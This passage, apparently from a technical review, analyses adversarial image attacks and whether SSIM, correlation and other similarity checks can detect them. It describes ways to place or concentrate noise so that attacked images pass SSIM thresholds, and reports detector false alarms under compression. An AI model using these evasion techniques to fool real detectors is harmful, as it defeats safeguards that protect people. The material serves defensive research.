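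PSNR also did not always match people's ratings. An FGSM image with a PSNR of 28.35 dB got an average rating of 0.33 out of 1. An image from another attack, which distorts the picture's geometry, had a lower PSNR of 27.36 dB but a higher rating of 0.58.

Liu and colleagues propose A2SM as a replacement. This neural network compares features of the two images and gives more weight to patches where the noise is strong or the original image has important content. They trained it on part of their own ratings, which seems to account for much of its lead. When they trained it instead on a collection of images with ordinary damage, its correlation with the ratings for adversarial noise was 0.873, slightly below that of PSNR.

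A2SM wouldn't solve the defender's problem, because it also needs the clean image. Liu and colleagues designed it for attackers, who have that image. Its scores are also easy to inflate. Adding a little FGSM noise (ε = 0.005) raised them by 0.09 to 0.20 on average, depending on how noisy the image already was. The team therefore recommends A2SM only for judging finished images, and advises attackers to use simpler measures while making them.

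People sometimes notice changes that attack designers expect them to miss. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) studied unrestricted attacks, which may recolour or redraw parts of a picture instead of adding faint noise. They criticise earlier papers on such attacks for skipping quality tests or relying on automated measures that predict human perception poorly. In their study of 346 people, none of the six attacks tested produced imperceptible changes.

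### Reversing a ranking with invisible noise

The similarity measures can themselves be attacked. Ghildyal and Liu used an existing collection of image sets, each containing a reference and two distorted versions, in which people had chosen the version that looked more like the reference. They kept the 12,227 sets on which everyone agreed and shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels. They then added faint noise to the preferred version until the measure ranked it as the less similar one.

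FGSM changed each pixel by at most about 6 grey levels, and PGD by at most about 4. A third attack changed only one pixel. The table shows the share of sets in which each measure matched the human choice before any attack, and the share of those matches that each attack reversed. DISTS, like LPIPS, compares features from a neural network.

| Measure | Matched people at first | Reversed by FGSM | Reversed by PGD | Reversed by one pixel |
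|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 80% | 39% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 81% | 70% | 54% | 18% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 92% | 64% | 78% | 82% |
| DISTS | 91% | 27% | 21% | 67% |

SSIM was about as accurate as MSE at the start, but much easier to mislead with noise spread over the whole picture. Changing one pixel affects only the windows that contain it, which probably explains why SSIM did best in that test. (The researchers worked with the L2 distance, the square root of the summed squared differences, which ranks images of the same size exactly as MSE does.)

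These attacks need access to the measure, but SSIM is a public formula. Noise designed against LPIPS also transferred to SSIM to some extent. The strongest combined attack, which moved pixels slightly and then added PGD noise, reversed 26% of the SSIM rankings that had matched people's judgments.

Ghildyal and Liu's main experiment made similar pictures score as less similar. That would help someone get past a copyright check, or make a harmless picture set off a detector of adversarial noise. An attacker hiding adversarial noise needs to raise the score instead. Ghildyal and Liu report that they could also make the less similar picture score as more similar. They checked by eye that the noise was invisible, but did not survey other people.

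### Noise that people miss

In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) tested how strong adversarial noise has to be before people notice it. They showed 330 online participants 50 pictures of birds each, one at a time, without the original for comparison. The pictures came from ten photographs, each shown clean and with noise of up to 1, 2, 4 and 8 grey levels. Participants said whether they thought each picture had been altered.

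The participants spotted more than 80% of the altered pictures at 8 grey levels and a majority at 4, but did poorly at 1 and 2. People would probably notice less in everyday use, because the participants had seen examples of the noise beforehand and four out of five test pictures were altered.

The classifiers failed on perturbations that people did not notice. An ordinary ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, correctly classified 73.7% of the clean bird photographs, 0.15% at a perturbation strength of 1 grey level and none at 2. An attacker therefore has little reason to use noise of 8 grey levels against a model without special protection.

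SSIM does respond to the noise that people notice. In *RAID*, which uses different pictures, the mean SSIM was 0.85 at 8 grey levels. If every window behaved like the average one, the SSIM formula would give about 0.997 at 1 grey level. A check that tolerates ordinary differences between harmless images would catch the noise at 8 grey levels and miss it at 1, much as a person would. It could still be useful in an unwatched car or server, but only against attackers who use more noise than they need.

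## Does a single scaling factor make an attack easier to catch?

Khalid and colleagues argued that correlation and SSIM can expose older attacks because a single number scales all of their noise. The fairest test of this claim gives the defender the best possible reference, the exact clean image. It should measure how far each score falls for noise of a given strength, and how much of that fall an attacker could avoid by placing the noise differently.

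### Both scores as functions of the scaling factor

Write the attacked image as y = x + s · n, where x is the clean image, n is the noise pattern and s is the global scaling factor. Suppose the noise averages zero and is unrelated to the picture. The covariance between the two images is then just σx², the variance of the clean image, and the variance of the attacked image is σx² + s²σn². Putting these into the formula for the correlation coefficient gives

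r = σx² / (σx · √(σx² + s²σn²)) = 1 / √(1 + s²σn²/σx²)

For SSIM in one window, the averages are equal, so the brightness term is 1 and the rest becomes

SSIM = (2σx² + C2) / (2σx² + s²σn² + C2)

These formulas give the same results as the earlier hand calculation for the four-pixel window. With a window variance of 8 and a noise variance of 16, the correlation is 0.577 and the SSIM is 0.823.

It helps to look at how far each score falls below 1. For faint noise,

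1 − r ≈ s²σn² / (2σx²)

1 − SSIM ≈ s²σn² / (2σx² + C2)

Both losses shrink with the square of the scaling factor s, so halving s cuts them to a quarter. The two expressions are nearly the same apart from C2. In practice, the scores differ mainly because correlation divides by the variance of the whole image, while SSIM divides by the variance of each small window.

Larkin (2015), in *Structural Similarity Index SSIMplified*, derives a similar formula by rewriting SSIM in terms of the two images' sum and difference. When the images have the same average, 1 − SSIM is the variance of their difference divided by the sum of their variances. Larkin concludes that the covariance in SSIM is "the mean square error (MSE) in disguise", and that SSIM measures how visible the noise is against the detail around it. He proposes replacing SSIM with a simpler ratio of this kind.

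Adversarial noise may be somewhat correlated with the picture, because the attacker calculates it from the picture. This hardly matters for faint noise. A correlation of ρ between the noise and the picture multiplies the loss in r by about 1 − ρ², so even a correlation of 0.3 would reduce the loss by only 9%.

### A picture that is half sky

Suppose half of a picture is nearly flat, like a clear sky, with a standard deviation of 2 grey levels in every window. The other half is textured, like foliage, with a standard deviation of 40. The sky is also about 82 grey levels brighter than the foliage, which brings the variance of the whole picture to 2,500. The table compares four ways of adding noise.

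| Noise | MSE | SSIM, flat half | SSIM, textured half | Mean SSIM | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±8 everywhere | 64 | 0.510 | 0.981 | 0.745 | 0.987 |
| ±1 in the flat half, about ±11.3 in the textured half | 64 | 0.985 | 0.962 | 0.974 | 0.987 |
| ±8 in the textured half only | 32 | 1 | 0.981 | 0.990 | 0.994 |
| ±1 everywhere | 1 | 0.985 | 0.9997 | 0.992 | 0.9998 |

With noise of ±8 everywhere, nearly all of the SSIM loss comes from the sky. In the first formula for SSIM, the noise variance of 64 is almost as large as the 2 · 4 + 58.52 = 66.52 for the flat half, but much smaller than the 2 · 1,600 + 58.52 = 3,258.52 for the textured half. The correlation barely changes because 64 is also small relative to the overall variance of 2,500.

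The second row has the same total energy, and so the same MSE, but most of the energy is now in the foliage. The mean SSIM rises from 0.745 to 0.974, while the correlation stays at 0.987 because it depends only on the total energy.

*TrISec* sets limits of 0.95 for correlation and 0.99 for SSIM. All four kinds of noise pass the correlation limit, but only the last two pass the SSIM limit, even though one of them has 32 times the energy of the other.

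SSIM can exaggerate the damage in flat areas. In an extreme example from *Understanding SSIM*, two images made with one-pixel checkerboard patterns score close to zero, although people can hardly tell them apart on a screen with small enough pixels.

### One factor is not the same as uniform noise

The first and last rows of the table both have a single scaling factor, 8 in one case and 1 in the other. But an attacker could also multiply the uneven pattern in the second row by a single factor. If the attacker halved it, the noise would still be about eleven times as strong in the foliage as in the sky, and it would still score much better than uniform noise with the same energy.

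FGSM noise lowers SSIM so much because the sign function makes every pixel change by the same amount, not because the noise is scaled by a single factor. L-BFGS lets the change vary from pixel to pixel, so its noise can still be uneven after being scaled by one number.

An attacker cares about the effect on the classifier, so comparing perturbations with equal effect is more relevant than comparing those with equal energy. In the weighted-sum model that Goodfellow and colleagues used, changing only the foliage, the textured half of the picture, by ±2 has the same effect as changing every pixel by ±1, provided that the weights are about equally large in both halves. Moving the noise into the foliage raises the mean SSIM from 0.992 to 0.9994, which makes the attack harder to detect with SSIM. But it also doubles the MSE from 1 to 2 and lowers the correlation from 0.9998 to 0.9996, which makes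 the attack slightly easier to detect with correlation.

The gain is larger if the attacker uses the whole SSIM allowance. Under a limit of 0.99, uniform noise in whole grey levels can't exceed ±1 in this picture, since ±2 already scores 0.971. Noise in the textured half alone can reach ±8 and would affect the classifier four times as much. Uniform noise would be the better choice only if the weights in the sky added up to more than seven times those in the foliage.

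The 2018 claim is partly true. Uniform noise lowers SSIM mostly in flat areas, which makes an attacker who needs strong noise easier to catch. An attacker who needs only faint noise doesn't have this problem. In the experiment by Redgrave and Czajka, noise of 1 grey level made an ordinary classifier get almost every bird photograph wrong. Noise of ±1 everywhere passes both limits in the half-sky picture, and would fail the SSIM limit only if more than about two-thirds of the picture were flat.

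Placement matters more against a hardened network, which can often withstand noise this faint.

### Why the updates in TrISec can't reshape the noise

The two similarity updates in *TrISec* each multiply the whole noise pattern by one number, so the sky keeps the same share of the noise however often the attack applies them. Any improvement over a single scaling factor must come from the optimisation between these cuts, which minimises

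C = Σ (a_j − y_j)²

where a_j is the probability that the network gives to label j, and y_j is the probability the attacker wants. This cost contains neither correlation nor SSIM. The attack has no reason to move noise from a flat area to a textured one, unless the network happens to be more sensitive there.

The optimisation could still help in other ways. It uses the size of each gradient as well as its sign, so it can put more noise where the network responds most. It also ran for more than 25,000 iterations in one example, while FGSM takes a single step, and a longer search may find fainter noise that works. To separate these effects from those of the similarity updates, Khalid and colleagues would have had to compare *TrISec* with a multi-step attack that ran equally long and used the smallest ε that still fooled the network.

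An attack that really included SSIM in its objective could minimise C + λ · (1 − SSIM), where λ sets the weight given to SSIM. The gradient of the second term would push noise out of flat areas pixel by pixel.

The correlation formula can also roughly check the claim that these scores would catch FGSM. Khalid and colleagues' unscaled FGSM noise had a correlation of 0.72 with the clean image, which means that s²σn²/σx² was about 0.93. The correlation rises above 0.95 when the attacker multiplies the noise by less than about 0.34. At a factor of 0.01, where the attack still worked, the correlation should be about 0.99995, so a check that flags correlations below 0.95 would have missed it.

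The answer for SSIM is less certain. If the picture had a standard deviation of 50 grey levels, the noise at a factor of 0.01 would have a variance of about 0.23, and even a flat window would score 0.996, above the limit of 0.99. However, Khalid and colleagues report an SSIM of 99.699% for noise so weak that FGSM had stopped working. The formula gives at least 0.99996 at a factor of 0.001, so their software may have rounded the pixels or used different constants. In that case, the SSIM at 0.01 could have been much lower than the formula predicts.

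### An image with 1% of its windows ruined

Khalid and colleagues added SSIM to their attack to keep the noise from concentrating in one place, which a high correlation does not prevent. But a high SSIM can still allow this, because the SSIM of an image is an average over windows. If 99% of the windows are untouched and score 1, and the other 1% are ruined and score 0, the average is 0.99, which meets their limit.

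An attacker can get a higher mean SSIM by concentrating the noise, because once a window's score is close to zero, more noise there barely lowers it. If all the energy from ±8 noise over the whole half-sky picture goes into 1% of the area, all of it sky, the noise there is ±80. Those windows score about 0.01, but the mean SSIM is 0.990, compared with 0.745 when the same energy is spread evenly. The correlation is still 0.987.

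Windows overlap, so a ruined patch also affects windows that cover only part of it. In a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, an 11 by 11 window has 990² = 980,100 possible positions. A patch of 89 by 89 pixels affects 99² = 9,801 of them, exactly 1%. An attacker could replace that patch with anything and still have a mean SSIM of at least 0.99, as long as the average SSIM of the affected windows was not below zero. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, an attacker could do the same with a patch of 11 by 11.

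A defender could look at the lowest-scoring windows instead of the average, much as Quiring and colleagues searched for small altered areas. In the half-sky picture, this would expose the ruined patch and also make uniform noise easier to catch. The lowest windows score 0.510 with ±8 everywhere, compared with 0.962 when most of the energy is in the foliage. But the threshold would have to allow for the worst windows of harmless images, which may also score low.

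### Attacks that follow the picture's texture

*In Pursuit of Preserving the Fidelity of Adversarial Images* (Clements and Lao, 2022) presents attacks that adjust the noise at each pixel to how much the picture can hide there. It focuses on models that are both hardened against attacks and monitored by people, because an attacker then needs strong noise that nobody notices.

Their method changes PGD, the multi-step relative of FGSM. Before each step, it calculates a weight for every pixel, and the weight limits how far that pixel can move. The overall limit on the change stays in place. Clements and Lao tried three rules for the weights:

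- Otsu's method sorts pixels into groups by brightness, and the attack avoids pushing a pixel from one group into another.
- A variance filter measures the variation around each pixel, and the attack avoids smooth areas.
- An SSIM map compares the image before and after a trial step, window by window, and the attack avoids pixels where the change would be most noticeable.

The printed formulas for the last two rules seem to do the opposite of what the text describes. They give the largest weights, and so the tightest limits, to the most varied areas or to those with the highest SSIM. The results suggest that the actual program restricts the smooth areas, as the text says.

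In one experiment, Clements and Lao adjusted the attacks to all have the same SSIM, then counted how often they fooled three CIFAR-10 classifiers. The attacker had full access to each classifier.

| Classifier | PGD | Otsu's method | Variance filter | SSIM map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 76.9% | 87.7% | 92.3% | 93.9% |
| WRN-40-4 | 59.7% | 63.5% | 74.5% | 77.1% |
| Hardened network | 63.4% | 68.1% | 76.0% | 79.6% |

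This is the best direct evidence that shaping the noise helps against an SSIM check. With the SSIM map, the attack succeeded 16 to 17 percentage points more often than PGD at the same SSIM score. A defender with the clean image and a threshold just below that score would miss both attacks, and the shaped one would succeed more often. But PGD, which changes most pixels by the same amount, still worked on well over half of the images.

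Clements and Lao also measured the quality of the attacked images. On ImageNet, they had adjusted the step size so that the shaped attacks succeeded as often as PGD in the same number of iterations, and the ImageNet quality scores probably come from that setting. They don't give success rates with the CIFAR-10 scores.

The shaped noise was both weaker and better placed than PGD's, so the SSIM scores alone don't show which difference mattered. The formula for faint noise can roughly separate the two effects, because the SSIM loss of a fixed pattern is proportional to its energy. The last column of the table uses this rule to estimate the SSIM of PGD noise scaled down to the energy of each shaped attack.

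| Images and attack | Energy, relative to PGD | Reported SSIM | Estimated SSIM of weaker PGD noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 1.00 | 0.885 | 0.885 |
| CIFAR-10, Otsu's method | 0.50 | 0.936 | 0.942 |
| CIFAR-10, variance filter | 0.34 | 0.980 | 0.961 |
| CIFAR-10, SSIM map | 0.39 | 0.948 | 0.955 |
| ImageNet, PGD | 1.00 | 0.958 | 0.958 |
| ImageNet, Otsu's method | 0.72 | 0.969 | 0.970 |
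| ImageNet, variance filter | 0.58 | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| ImageNet, SSIM map | 0.92 | 0.961 | 0.961 |

In five of the six shaped attacks, weaker noise alone would explain the higher SSIM. Only the variance filter on CIFAR-10 did clearly better. It lost about half as much SSIM as PGD's pattern would at the same energy. Scaling down PGD's noise would also make it fool the classifier less often, so the main advantage of the shaped attacks may be that they need less noise to succeed, rather than that they hide the same amount of noise better.

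The ImageNet scores for PGD correspond to a typical change of about 18 grey levels, but Clements and Lao say their ImageNet examples are limited to 0.03 of the range, or less than 8 grey levels. The ImageNet scores may come from other settings or a different pixel scale.

The improvement was larger in human ratings than in SSIM. Clements and Lao asked 86 participants to rate the images from 1 (best) to 5. On ImageNet, the SSIM map improved the average rating from 2.24 to 1.67 but raised SSIM only from 0.958 to 0.961.

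### Masking FGSM

A simpler approach is to calculate ordinary FGSM noise and then remove it from the smooth parts of the picture. Hassan, Younis and colleagues, in *Integrating Single-Shot Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) with Classical Image Processing Techniques*, did this with the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. They divided each picture into 5-by-5-pixel patches and measured how much each patch varied, using statistics such as variance and entropy, which is high when a patch contains many different pixel values. They turned the measurements into a mask, set everything below a threshold to zero, and multiplied the FGSM noise by the mask.

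They also tried different values of ε for red, green and blue. The table shows the results for Inception V3, the hardest of their four classifiers to fool. The success rates are for the lowest mask thresholds, but the variance mask's SSIM of 0.71 is for its highest.

| Attack | Fooled Inception V3 | Mean SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary FGSM | 78.12% | 0.62 |
| Variance mask, same ε for all colours | 74.84% | 0.62 |
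| Variance mask, different ε for each colour | 72.51% | 0.71 |
| Entropy mask, different ε for each colour | 70.61% | 0.71 |

With the entropy mask and different ε values, SSIM rose by 0.09 while the success rate fell by 7.5 percentage points. The variance mask had no effect on SSIM until Hassan and colleagues also changed the colours, which reduced the MSE from 0.018 to 0.013 on a scale where white is 1. By the same rule as before, weakening ordinary FGSM to that MSE would give an SSIM of at most about 0.73, so the lower MSE can account for all of the gain in SSIM.

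Their best score was an SSIM of 0.88, with an entropy threshold of 0.7 and a different ε for each colour. They don't report how often these images fooled a classifier. The average MSE at that threshold was 0.006, a third of the original. Reducing the energy of ordinary FGSM noise by that much would give an SSIM of up to 0.87, so the mask may have done little more than weaken the noise.

All of these images have much stronger noise than an attacker needs today. An MSE of 0.018 corresponds to a typical change of about 34 grey levels per pixel, and none of the average scores comes near 0.99. Comparing each image with its clean original would catch nearly all of them, masked or not.

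### Matching the picture's frequencies

Noise can also follow an image's frequencies instead of its smooth and textured areas. An image is a sum of waves, from low frequencies, which are slow changes in brightness across the whole scene, to high frequencies, which are fine detail that alternates from pixel to pixel. In most photographs the low frequencies are much stronger. *MANI-Pure* (2025), which proposes a way to clean attacked images, found that adversarial images resemble clean ones in the low and middle frequencies but differ in the high ones.

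Masatomo Yoshida and Masahiro Okuda designed an attack called IFAP (input-frequency adaptive adversarial perturbation) to remove this difference. It calculates noise from the model's gradients, splits the noise into waves with the discrete cosine transform, and limits the strength of each wave according to the picture's own spectrum. The shape of the noise therefore varies from picture to picture. Earlier attacks of this kind used the same frequency bands for every picture.

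Doshisha University's *Stress-Testing AI Vision Systems* (2026) describes tests of IFAP on images of house numbers, general objects, and textures such as terrain and fabric. According to the university, IFAP was clearly better than existing attacks in structural and textural similarity, and still fooled many kinds of network. The researchers also introduced a measure that compares the shape of the noise's spectrum with that of the picture. IFAP should do well on this measure because the attack limits the noise in almost the same way. The university gives no SSIM scores or success rates, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would remain if the attacks were compared at equal success rates.

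SSIM should rise somewhat, because slow waves change neighbouring pixels in the same direction, so part of the noise only makes a whole window brighter or darker. This barely lowers SSIM in a window of medium brightness. If half the energy of the ±8 noise in the half-sky picture became slow changes of this kind, the SSIM of the flat half would rise from 0.510 to about 0.67, while the MSE and the correlation would stay the same.

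But the spectrum of a whole picture describes which waves it contains, not where they are. In the half-sky picture, noise with the same spectrum could still put fine waves like those in the foliage into the sky. To avoid this, an attacker would have to limit the noise in each region separately.

Other attacks change different frequencies. The supplement to *DASH* describes SSAH, which penalises changes to the low frequencies and so pushes the noise into fine detail. AdvDrop removes high-frequency components that people can't see, and PerC-AL minimises the perceived colour difference. These attacks may all be hard to see and still have different SSIM scores, because SSIM responds to high-frequency changes in smooth areas and often ignores colour.

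### The closest thing to a fair test

Bonnet and colleagues came nearer to a proper comparison when they rearranged the noise in finished adversarial images to hide it from steganalysis. One of their rules gives a change of ℓ grey levels at a pixel a cost of ℓ²/σ², where σ² is an estimate of the local variance. The best change is then

ℓ = λ · g · σ² / 2

Here g measures how strongly the pixel affects the classifier, and λ sets how much weight the attack gives to fooling it. The program searches for the smallest λ at which the image still fools the classifier. It also rounds each change and keeps it close to the corresponding change in the original attack, which limits how much noise the program can move.

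SSIM leads to almost the same rule. For faint noise, changing a pixel by ℓ lowers SSIM roughly in proportion to ℓ²/(2σx² + C2), so an attacker who wanted the highest SSIM would make each change proportional to g · (2σx² + C2). In the half-sky picture, the noise would be 49 times as strong in the foliage as in the sky if both halves affected the classifier equally. An attacker with the clean picture can easily calculate these changes. Noise hidden from steganalysis should therefore score fairly well on SSIM too, although Bonnet and colleagues did not measure its SSIM.

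Their most effective rule divides the penalty for a change by nine if the change has the same sign as the average of nearby changes already made. Like IFAP, this favours noise that shifts neighbouring pixels in the same direction.

For three of their four attacks, Bonnet and colleagues compared these images with a baseline that rounds the pixels to keep the total change small. Both kinds of image had to fool the classifier. The team trained the detectors on 17,000 photographs and tested them on 1,000 others. The sharp drop in detection, despite the higher energy of the shaped noise, is strong evidence that where the noise is placed affects whether a real detector catches it. But the detectors used relations between neighbouring pixels, not correlation or SSIM with a reference image.

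None of these studies compares uniform and shaped noise at equal success and equal energy, with a working similarity check. An experiment to do this could attack each photograph in both ways at several values of MSE and keep only the pairs where both versions fooled the classifier. A correlation detector and an SSIM detector would then score every image, with thresholds set to flag, say, 1% of harmless images. The experiment should include a third group, in which a single factor scales a fixed pattern that already follows the picture's texture. If that group were as hard to catch as the other shaped images, the single factor could not be what makes an attack easier to catch.

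Judging from the formulas, correlation should catch uniform and shaped noise equally often when the clean image is the reference, and SSIM should catch uniform noise more often than shaped noise when the pictures have large smooth areas. With a processed copy as the reference, this difference may disappear for noise of 1 or 2 grey levels, because the processing changes the picture more than either kind of noise does.

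## Do the scores survive ordinary processing and informed attackers?

Harmless images rarely match their references exactly, because cameras add noise and websites compress and resize uploads. A similarity check is useful only if these changes lower the scores less than an attack does. It must also work against an attacker who knows about the check and tries to keep the scores high.

### How harmless processing changes the scores

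JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of 64 waves, from slow changes in brightness to fine detail. It then rounds the strength of each wave to a multiple of a step size, with the largest steps for fine detail. In the most common software, the steps for brightness run from 4 to 48 at quality 80, and from 10 to 121 at quality 50.

Rounding removes any wave weaker than half a step, so compression can completely erase the faint texture of a clear sky, which contains only weak waves. In the half-sky picture from the previous section, the sky windows have a variance of 4. If compression flattened such a window without changing its average, the SSIM there would be 58.52 / (4 + 58.52) = 0.936. Adversarial noise gives 0.985 in the same window at ±1 and 0.943 at ±2, so the harmless compression would look more suspicious than either attack.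 Correlation does only slightly better. Flattening the whole sky gives a correlation of 0.9996, between the scores for noise of ±1 (0.9998) and ±2 (0.9992) over the whole picture.

Compression can also erase the attack. Noise of ±1 that varies independently from pixel to pixel adds about 1 to the typical strength of each wave. At quality 80, even the smallest step removes waves weaker than 2, so most of this noise disappears from flat areas. In those areas, the compressed attack image may look almost the same as the compressed original.

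Resizing blends neighbouring pixels and loses fine detail, so harmless pictures in *Decamouflage* averaged only 0.91 after shrinking and enlarging. Taking a second picture has a similar effect. In *A Simulation Framework for Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2024), pairs of raw camera images had an average SSIM of about 0.9 without an attack. The paper's attack disturbs the camera's sensor with electromagnetic signals and lowers SSIM to about 0.5, so a threshold between the two averages would catch many such attacks. But an image with faint adversarial noise and an SSIM of 0.96 would score higher than the average harmless pair.

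If the defender makes the reference by smoothing the suspect image, harmless processing can move the score in either direction. A compressed picture has little fine detail left to remove, so it looks more like its smoothed copy, while a grainy picture looks less like its copy. If the filter replaces each pixel with the average of the 3 by 3 block around it, independent sensor noise with a standard deviation of 3 grey levels adds 9 · 8/9 = 8 to the MSE between the picture and the copy. FGSM noise with ε = 3 adds about the same amount if its signs vary independently between pixels. The defender therefore can't tell a grainy night photograph from an attacked daylight one by how much noise the filter removes.

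### False alarms in a deepfake contest

*Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (Kim, Kim and Woo, 2026) describes an entry to ImageCLEF 2026, a contest in making and detecting fake faces. The team, which is not the one behind *Decamouflage*, made 1,002 fake faces and added noise of at most 2 grey levels so that deepfake detectors, the classifiers under attack here, would label the faces "real" instead of "fake". After the contest, they looked for ways to detect the noise.

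None of Kim and colleagues' methods uses correlation or SSIM. The first crops the image in three ways and measures how much the outputs of eight classifiers change. In a trial, it separated attack images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.981 and flagged fewer than 0.5% of the clean fakes. When they then ran it on the contest's test images, false alarms depended heavily on compression.

| Estimated JPEG quality | Images | False positive rate |
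|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 556 | 87.2% |
| 50 to 59 | 618 | 71.7% |
| 60 to 69 | 469 | 43.1% |
| 70 to 79 | 823 | 23.0% |
| 80 to 89 | 1,091 | 10.5% |
| 90 and above | 2,445 | 6.7% |

Across all these images, the false positive rate was about 27%. The organisers had not said how they processed the images, so the team estimated the compression quality from visible block edges. A controlled test on twenty real photographs also supports compression as the explanation. Compressing the photographs changed the classifiers' answers in almost the same pattern as an attack did, while blur and most kinds of added noise produced less similar patterns.

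A second method measured how far an image's internal features were from those of ordinary images. It had an AUROC of 1.000 in a trial with 100 ordinary images and 100 attack images. On the full test set, it detected none of the team's own 1,002 attack images. The ordinary images there varied much more than those in the trial, so the original threshold no longer worked.

The third method is the closest to comparing a picture with a reference made from the picture itself. It passes the picture through a 3 by 3 median filter and measures how much the classifier's output changes. For one classifier, which combines the pretrained networks SigLIP and DINOv2, this measure separated attacks aimed at that classifier from clean fakes with an AUROC of 0.997. But when the team combined two classifiers and compared attacks with real photographs compressed at quality 80, the AUROC was 0.530, close to chance.

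Compression alone doesn't explain this drop, because the second test also used different classifiers and real faces instead of fake ones. The SigLIP and DINOv2 classifier on its own still separated attacks aimed at it from the compressed photographs with an AUROC of 0.834. For attacks aimed at another classifier, its AUROC fell from 0.872 to 0.225. A value that far below 0.5 means the classifier usually rated the compressed photographs as more suspicious than the attacks.

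Kim and colleagues improved the method by measuring the classifier's raw score, or logit, before it is converted to a probability. Very large and very small logits all become probabilities close to 1 or 0, and rounding hides the differences between them. In one classifier, filtering changed the logit of attack images by 31 on average, but by only 0.30 when the team calculated the change from probabilities.

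They tried the raw scores of six classifiers that share a pretrained network but differ in their later training. The one called EFFORT worked best. The table shows its AUROC for attacks on four kinds of fake faces. The last column combines the results of four filters.

| Attacked images | Uncompressed, one filter | JPEG quality 80, one filter | JPEG quality 80, four filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team's contest entries | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
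| Other AI-generated faces | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Swapped faces | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Faces with altered expressions | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

For swapped faces, the AUROC with one filter fell from 0.85 at quality 95 to 0.47 at quality 70. No combination of filters worked at quality 70 or below. The team suggests that heavy compression erases the fine noise the filters respond to.

If compression erased all of the noise, the attack should fail too, and there would be little left to detect. Kim and colleagues don't report how many attacks still fooled EFFORT at quality 70. But in *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World*, Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2024) found that attacks on detectors of AI-generated images still worked after the kind of processing that social media sites apply to uploads.

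These results are discouraging for an SSIM check, though they don't test one directly. Comparing the classifier's outputs should work better on faint noise than comparing pixels, but compression disrupted even that comparison.

### One attack among 10,000 images

Suppose one image in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 99% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless images. In a million images, it would flag 99 of the 100 attacks and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless images, so fewer than 1% of the flagged images would be attacks.

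The false positive rate would have to be about 0.01% for half of the alarms to be real. Small tests can't show that a detector is this good, because one that flags none of 100 harmless images could still have a false positive rate of 2% or 3%. The rate for the least compressed images in the contest was 6.7%, which would produce about 67,000 false alarms in a million images.

Many studies test detectors on far more attacks than a working system would see. Abhulimhen, Begashaw and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Scale Isolation Forest Approach for Real-Time Detection and Filtering*, tested an FGSM detector on video frames from vehicles. They used 10,000 clean frames and 50,000 attacked ones, and report that the detector caught 97.5% of the attacks and that 98.2% of its alarms were real. If these figures cover the whole set, the detector flagged about 890 clean frames, or 8.9%. With one attack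 in 10,000 frames, the same detector would raise about 900 false alarms for every real one. (The reported overall accuracy of 98.7% doesn't fit the other two figures, which imply 96.4%.)

Kim and colleagues describe a related mistake in their main contest entry. They added a rule for labelling faces as fake because it caught 825 more fakes and raised 392 more false alarms. But their calibration set had 5,000 fakes and only 2,000 real faces, so the rule caught an additional 16.5% of the fakes and wrongly flagged an additional 19.6% of the real faces. In the contest, their system recognised only 43% to 57% of the real photographs as real.

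### Attacks with a minimum SSIM

An informed attacker who has the clean image can calculate its SSIM with each altered version and reject any version that scores too low. Hameed and György (2021), in *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks*, built an attack that searches for an image the classifier gets wrong while keeping SSIM above a chosen minimum. They wanted to make attack images look better, not to evade a detector, but an image must meet the same requirement to pass an SSIM detector that has the clean original.

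The tests used only hardened classifiers, since ordinary ones are too easy to fool. On handwritten digits, PGD fooled the network in 7% of cases. The SSIM attack succeeded almost every time with no minimum SSIM, and more than 80% of the time with a minimum of 0.8. The elastic-net attack (EAD), which limits the size of the noise instead of SSIM, did equally well for minimums up to 0.8. Above that, a version of the SSIM attack that started from EAD's result did best.

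Hameed and György attacked three hardened CIFAR-10 classifiers. The SSIM attack succeeded every time against all three when it had no minimum SSIM to meet. On the classifier that resisted PGD best, it succeeded 10 percentage points more often than EAD at a minimum SSIM of 0.8, and 20 points more often at 0.9. They describe the 20-point difference as a relative improvement of almost 30%, which implies success rates of roughly 70% for EAD and 90% for the SSIM attack.

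A defender with the clean original and a threshold of 0.9 would therefore miss most attacks on this classifier. But these minimums are far below the limit of 0.99 in *TrISec*, and the paper gives no success rate for that limit. Its SSIM formula also uses averages over the whole image instead of small windows, which makes it less strict in flat areas. For a picture with a standard deviation of 50 grey levels, a whole-image SSIM of 0.9 allows noise of about 24 grey levels, and 0.99 still allows about 7, which is usually much more than it takes to make an ordinary classifier fail.

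Switching to another public similarity measure may not help the defender much. In *DASH*, attacks that used LPIPS to limit the noise gave similar results to those that used SSIM.

### Attacks on reconstruction error

A detector that makes its own reference copy is harder to test in this way, because the attack changes both the image and the copy. The nearest recent evidence comes from detectors of AI-generated images. These detectors rebuild an image with an image generator's autoencoder and measure how much the result differs from the original. The autoencoder can usually rebuild its own generator's images more accurately than real photographs, so a small difference suggests that the image is AI-generated.

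*Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, by Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer, tests three such detectors on 300 generated pictures and 100 real ones. The attack adds faint noise to generated pictures so that the autoencoder reconstructs them poorly, which makes the detectors classify them as real. Noise of 3 or 4 grey levels lowered all three detectors' AUROC to 0.5 or below.

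Attacks designed against one autoencoder also worked on others, so an attacker doesn't need to know exactly which one the defender uses. Mild compression at quality 90 helped the detectors slightly, but stronger compression hurt them more than it hurt the attack. One detector has an optional second score, calculated from the generator's noise-removal process. This score improved as the noise grew and restored some of the lost accuracy, mainly against the weaker of the two attacks.

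*Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) reports a similar collapse. Its attacks reduced the accuracy of three other reconstruction-based detectors to near zero.

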